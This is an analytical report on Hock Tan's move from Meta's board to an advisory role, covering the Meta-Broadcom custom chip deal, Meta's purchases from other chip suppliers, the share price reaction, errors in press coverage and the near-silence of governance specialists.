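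In June, Tan said that deliveries of the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2027, yet Broadcom expected to ship production chips to Meta in autumn 2026. The simplest explanation is that the 2026 chips belong to earlier orders and that most of the April commitment will consist of the generations due in 2027. Broadcom could also have moved the schedule forward, but Tan did not mention that in September, when he repeated the total of 3 GW through 2028. He said Broadcom had "line of sight" to that total, a sales term for demand the seller can see, which does not necessarily mean signed orders.

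### What Meta has bought from others

Meta's plans leave plenty of room for other suppliers. The News International reported a goal of 14 GW of computing capacity by 2027. Even if Meta had all 3 GW of the planned MTIA chips by then, a year earlier than Tan expects, they would make up only about a fifth of that capacity. The comparison is rough, because companies count gigawatts differently and not all of a data center's power goes to AI chips, but MTIA is clearly a minority of what Meta is building. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) also places it alongside "millions of bought Nvidia GPUs".

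One of Meta's reported purchases competes directly with MTIA. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, July 2026) describes an AMD chip with a third of the usual memory, adapted for recommendation systems. Memory is expensive, so the cut could make the chip much cheaper, though less versatile. If the report is right, Meta went to a competitor for a semi-custom chip in the area where its own chips were most established.

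The largest announcements came in October. Meta was about to sell up to $95 billion in stock to pay for AI infrastructure, and on October 27 it said Nvidia would buy $3 billion of its shares and AMD $1 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*. The $4 billion is payment to Meta for stock, not the price of any chips, and it doesn't indicate how many chips Meta will buy.

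The purchases were part of wider agreements. Meta will use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera central processors, and has adopted AMD's Helios, a rack that holds 72 GPUs. It will also buy more of Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, including switches and the chips that connect servers to the network. Broadcom probably welcomes this part least, because Spectrum-X competes with its most profitable AI products.

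Broadcom is taking part in the stock sale as well. Meta said the three suppliers were interested in buying up to $5 billion of shares in total, and Deutscher infers that Broadcom's share would be about $1 billion. In September Tan had said that Broadcom was arranging outside finance for only two of its six custom chip customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, because the other four, which included Meta, were secure enough to fund themselves. A $1 billion purchase would mean that Broadcom was helping to finance Meta too, though it does not prove Tan wrong, because the sum is a tiny part of Meta's spending.

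A stake of that size would be well under 0.1% of Meta at its May share price, far too small to give Broadcom any say in the company or make it an insider under the related-party rules. Broadcom's motive is more likely commercial. Bob Lang, founder of the options-trading service Explosive Options, told MarketWatch that chip companies "have a vested interest" in keeping their biggest customers able to pay. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, warned that investors need to know how much of a supplier's revenue comes from independent demand and how much its own investments support. The concern is still small with Broadcom, because its $1 billion would cover less than a tenth of the first gigawatt.

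### Has Tan steered Meta toward Broadcom?

Since Tan became an adviser, Meta has expanded its use of Nvidia's processors and networks and adopted AMD's racks, so he has not steered it to Broadcom alone. Liu's sources still expected Meta to work with several chip design companies. A supplier with real control over Meta's purchasing would have tried to prevent at least the Nvidia network deal.

Meta was a relatively small customer for Broadcom's custom chips, and its expected volume did not grow during Tan's first three months as an adviser. In September, Tan expected Anthropic to deploy 5 GW of Broadcom-supplied chips in 2027 and another 10 GW in 2028, and OpenAI to deploy 1.3 GW and then more than 5 GW. He had raised his expectations for both companies since June, but his figure for Meta was still 3 GW through 2028. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced him as an adviser. The comparison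 is imperfect because their needs differ from Meta's and Broadcom is helping them raise the money.

Tan also had less personal reason than before to push Meta for orders. His 2025 stock award pays the maximum if Broadcom's AI revenue passes $120 billion, and Broadcom now expects $230 billion in fiscal 2028. The company could lose Meta altogether and still pass $120 billion. Tan is still a large shareholder and a chief executive who wants to sell more chips, but an extra order from Meta is unlikely to affect how many shares he gets from the award.

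None of this shows what Meta would have bought without Tan's advice. Perhaps it would have given MediaTek a whole generation of MTIA, or bought even more from Nvidia. Meta's long list of suppliers may also reflect scarcity as much as independent judgment. Tan said in September that demand for 2027 exceeded the supply Broadcom had secured, and a company in a hurry to build 14 GW has to buy from nearly everyone, whatever its advisers prefer.

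The timing also makes it hard to judge Tan's influence as an adviser. Meta and Broadcom settled the outlines of their deal before he took that role, and the chips due by the end of 2027 were already on Meta's roadmap. AMD must also have started on its special version well before July, probably while Tan was on Meta's board, which suggests he did not have a veto as a director.

The chip generations after Astrid will be a better test. Chip designs have a two-year lead time, so Tan's advice in 2026 and 2027 could affect chips that arrive in 2028 and 2029. It would be a warning sign if Meta gave all of them to Broadcom without seeking other offers, or dropped a second design partner that had delivered on time. It would be reassuring if Meta split the work, or held a competition before buying the later gigawatts. Outsiders may see which company wins, but they are unlikely to see the losing offers.

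## How was the move received?

Broadcom's shares rose about 4% the day after the April 14 announcement, while Meta's only kept pace with the Nasdaq. Most news outlets treated Tan's exit as a detail of the chip deal and did not explain it. Governance specialists said almost nothing about it in public.

### What share prices can and cannot show

Meta and Broadcom announced the deal and Tan's departure after the stock market closed on Tuesday, April 14. Broadcom's shares rose in after-hours trading, by 3% according to CNBC and by 3.6% according to Ponsi (2026), in *Meta-Broadcom Deal Can Push S&P 500 to Milestone All-Time High*. CNBC described Meta's shares as flat, while Malik (2026), in *Why Did AVGO Stock Jump Over 3% In After-Hours Trading Today?*, reported a 0.5% rise. After-hours prices move quickly and few people trade, so these small differences probably reflect when each writer checked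 the price.

The next day's closing prices are a better guide. The prices below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), except the figure for the Magnificent Seven fund, which comes from Suresh's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Climb To Record Highs, Boosted By Tech Gains* (2026).

| | Change on April 15, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | +4.2% |
| Fund tracking the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies, including Meta | +2.6% |
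| Meta | +1.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.6% |
| S&P 500 | +0.8% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | +0.2% |

Broadcom clearly beat the rest of its industry. The semiconductor index includes Broadcom, so the other chip stocks as a group returned slightly less than 0.2%. Meta matched the Nasdaq and lagged the fund, so there is little sign that its investors reacted to the announcement.

Investors had good reasons to buy Broadcom shares unrelated to Tan's board seat. SiliconANGLE noted that reports earlier in the year had suggested Meta was struggling to bring its latest MTIA chips to market. Tan denied this in March, telling analysts that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well", but Meta's commitment to more than 1 gigawatt of chips was more convincing than an assurance from its supplier.

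Broadcom's shares were already rising before the announcement. They had gained about 30% since March 30, according to Malik, helped by an agreement on April 6 to produce Google's custom chips through 2031. The whole market was recovering because investors hoped the US war with Iran was ending. Ponsi calculated that the S&P 500 had gained 5.3% between April 7 and April 14.

Comparing Broadcom's stock with an index removes most of the market's general movement, but it cannot separate the effects of two pieces of company news released on the same evening. Tan gave notice on April 8. If Meta had filed its 8-K the next day, investors would have had several trading days to react to his exit before they learned of the deal.

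Even then, the effect on Meta's share price would probably have been too small to see. If investors believed that Tan's exit would help Meta negotiate 10% off the first gigawatt of chips, an order probably worth $11 billion to $20 billion, they would have expected Meta to save $1.1 billion to $2 billion. Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion, so that saving would justify a rise of about 0.1%, or less than a dollar a share. Its shares rose $10.60 on April 15, which was no more than the Nasdaq's rise in percentage terms.

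The news could have moved Meta's share price either way. A shareholder could have been glad that the board was rid of the conflict of interest but sorry to lose the only director who knew the chip business. The share price on May 27, when Tan's term ended, doesn't show how investors reacted, because they had known the date for six weeks.

### How the press reported the departure

For Reuters, Babu led with the chips and first mentioned Tan in the third paragraph. Bloomberg gave Tan's departure more weight, putting it in the headline and the second paragraph. CNBC did the same, and its headline, as listed in Devtake's *Meta just committed 1 gigawatt of custom AI chips with Broadcom*, ended "as Hock Tan decides to leave board". TechSpot left the departure to its last paragraph.

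News reports differed depending on which document the journalist used. CNBC relied on the 8-K, in which Meta did not mention the advisory role, so its article, which Ubirata Online republished, said that Tan would not stand for reelection but not that he would advise Meta. TechSpot also cited the filing and omitted the advisory role. Babu used the companies' joint statement, and so reported the advisory role but not when Tan would leave.

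The clearest accounts covered both Tan's departure from the board and his new advisory role. The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) put the advisory role in its subheading and explained that Tan would leave the board when his term expired. SiliconANGLE reported his decision not to stand for re-election and his new role near the end of its article.

None of these five outlets gave a reason for the exit beyond its connection with the deal. They also did not mention how much Meta was already paying Broadcom, although the $987 million total for 2024 had been public for a year. Without that figure, a reader could easily have taken the departure for routine turnover on a large board.

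Tom's Hardware was the exception, writing that Tan was leaving "ostensibly to avoid a conflict of interest". Later in the article, it said this was "likely" the purpose. "Likely" is the better word because "ostensibly" suggests that the companies had given the conflict as their reason, but they had cited only the scale of the partnership. The inference is sound, and it was useful to readers because the companies had not stated it.

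Tom's Hardware described the role in its subheading as one "that will allow him to control Meta's custom silicon plans", but its article gives no evidence for this. The article says Tan will "guide" the chip roadmap and "influence" infrastructure investments, which is close to Meta's own wording. "Influence" is a fair reading of Meta's "help shape", but control would require the power to approve or reject a design, which Meta did not give him.

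Other outlets understated the role. The Next Web, like SiliconANGLE, mentioned Meta's custom chip strategy but not the infrastructure investments.

Two days after the deal, Meta disclosed in its proxy statement that it had paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025. The Information, a technology news site, highlighted the figure as a rare view of what one customer pays Broadcom. The first articles about Tan's departure had already appeared, so many readers would have seen his departure and the payments as separate stories.

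### Errors in the coverage

The worst mistakes came from GMT8 Press, a financial news feed. Its item *Meta paid $15.6 billion to Broadcom last year* (2026) overstated the payments almost sevenfold in the headline, though the text below gave the correct figure of $2.3 billion. A second item published the same day, April 18, gave the amount as about 15.68 billion Chinese yuan (GMT8 Press, 2026), so somebody had evidently put a dollar sign on the yuan figure.

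That is a serious error for anyone judging Tan's independence. A payment of $15.6 billion would have been about a quarter of Broadcom's fiscal 2025 revenue, nearly five times Nasdaq's limit. A reader who believed the headline would have concluded that Meta's board broke the exchange's rules by counting Tan as independent.

Both items also reported that Tan "will join" Meta's board because of the expanded partnership. He had been on the board since February 2024 and was about to leave. GMT8 Press had itself reported three days earlier that he would leave. The second item calls him Chen Fuyang, the Mandarin form of his Chinese name. That and the yuan figure suggest that the feed was translating from Chinese, and a mistranslation could explain how "leave" became "join".

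Other errors concerned timing. One site republished the text of the Reuters article unchanged under a new headline, *Hock Tan Leaves Meta Board As It Extends Custom AI Chips Deal*, which sounds as if Tan left on April 14. The article said only that he "would leave". Business Today's *Meta strikes AI chip deal with Broadcom, commits 1GW capacity* (2026) reported that Tan had decided to "step down" and "join the company as an advisor". This also blurs the date, and could suggest that he was taking a job at Meta, when he was staying on as chief executive of Broadcom.

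Tan left Meta's board at the annual meeting on May 27, where Kate Kelly, the company's corporate secretary, announced his retirement, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026).

In a headline much like CNBC's, AllMind's *Meta commits to one gigawatt of custom chips with Broadcom* has Tan "agree" to leave the board instead of deciding to. That wording suggests somebody else proposed it, but there is no public evidence that anyone at Meta asked him to go. "Decides" is closer to Meta's filing.

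### Analysts, shareholders and governance specialists

Named experts have said very little about the move, either for or against it. No financial analyst, law professor or shareholder group has publicly assessed it in detail. The only public praise came from Meta, which thanked Tan for his service.

Market commentators were interested in the chips. Ponsi, who disclosed that he owned Broadcom shares, discussed the deal and the rally in chip stocks on the morning after the announcement without mentioning Tan's seat. Malik cited Goldman Sachs' praise for Broadcom's growing range of AI customers, but the bank had made that comment about the Google deal roughly a week earlier.

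Large shareholders had other complaints about Meta's board. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, withheld its vote from John Elkann before the May meeting because it doubted he had enough time for the job, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*. The fund also backed five of the ten shareholder proposals. It could not vote on Tan because he was not a candidate.

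None of those ten proposals dealt with Tan or with purchases from directors' companies. They covered subjects such as AI data, climate commitments, child safety and executive pay (*Meta AGM Results*). This is weak evidence that shareholders were content, because the deadline for proposals falls months before the meeting, too early for anyone to have submitted one in response to an announcement made in April.

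The silence is probably due in part to the fact that proxy advisers and large funds publish opinions mainly to explain votes. Tan decided not to run, so there was no vote on him, and his new role won't come up for one because shareholders do not elect advisers. Meta also published little about the role, so specialists had few terms to assess.

Glass Lewis gave the closest thing to an expert verdict in May 2025, a year before the move, when it objected to Tan's seat on the audit committee. It cited the size of the payments and Broadcom's role as a key partner in Meta's effort to design its own AI chips. The 2026 deal made the second reason much stronger.

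Glass Lewis also opposed Travis that year, but for a different reason. It held her, as chair of the audit committee, responsible for Meta's failure to manage risks while the company faced many lawsuits and investigations. Glass Lewis had therefore opposed both of the directors who left in May 2026.

Meta probably wasn't responding to critics when Tan left the board. Glass Lewis had opposed six of the fifteen candidates in 2025, and four of them, Peggy Alford, Marc Andreessen, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu, ran again in 2026. If criticism had been the reason, Alford and Andreessen would have been more likely to leave, since they had far more votes withheld than Tan.
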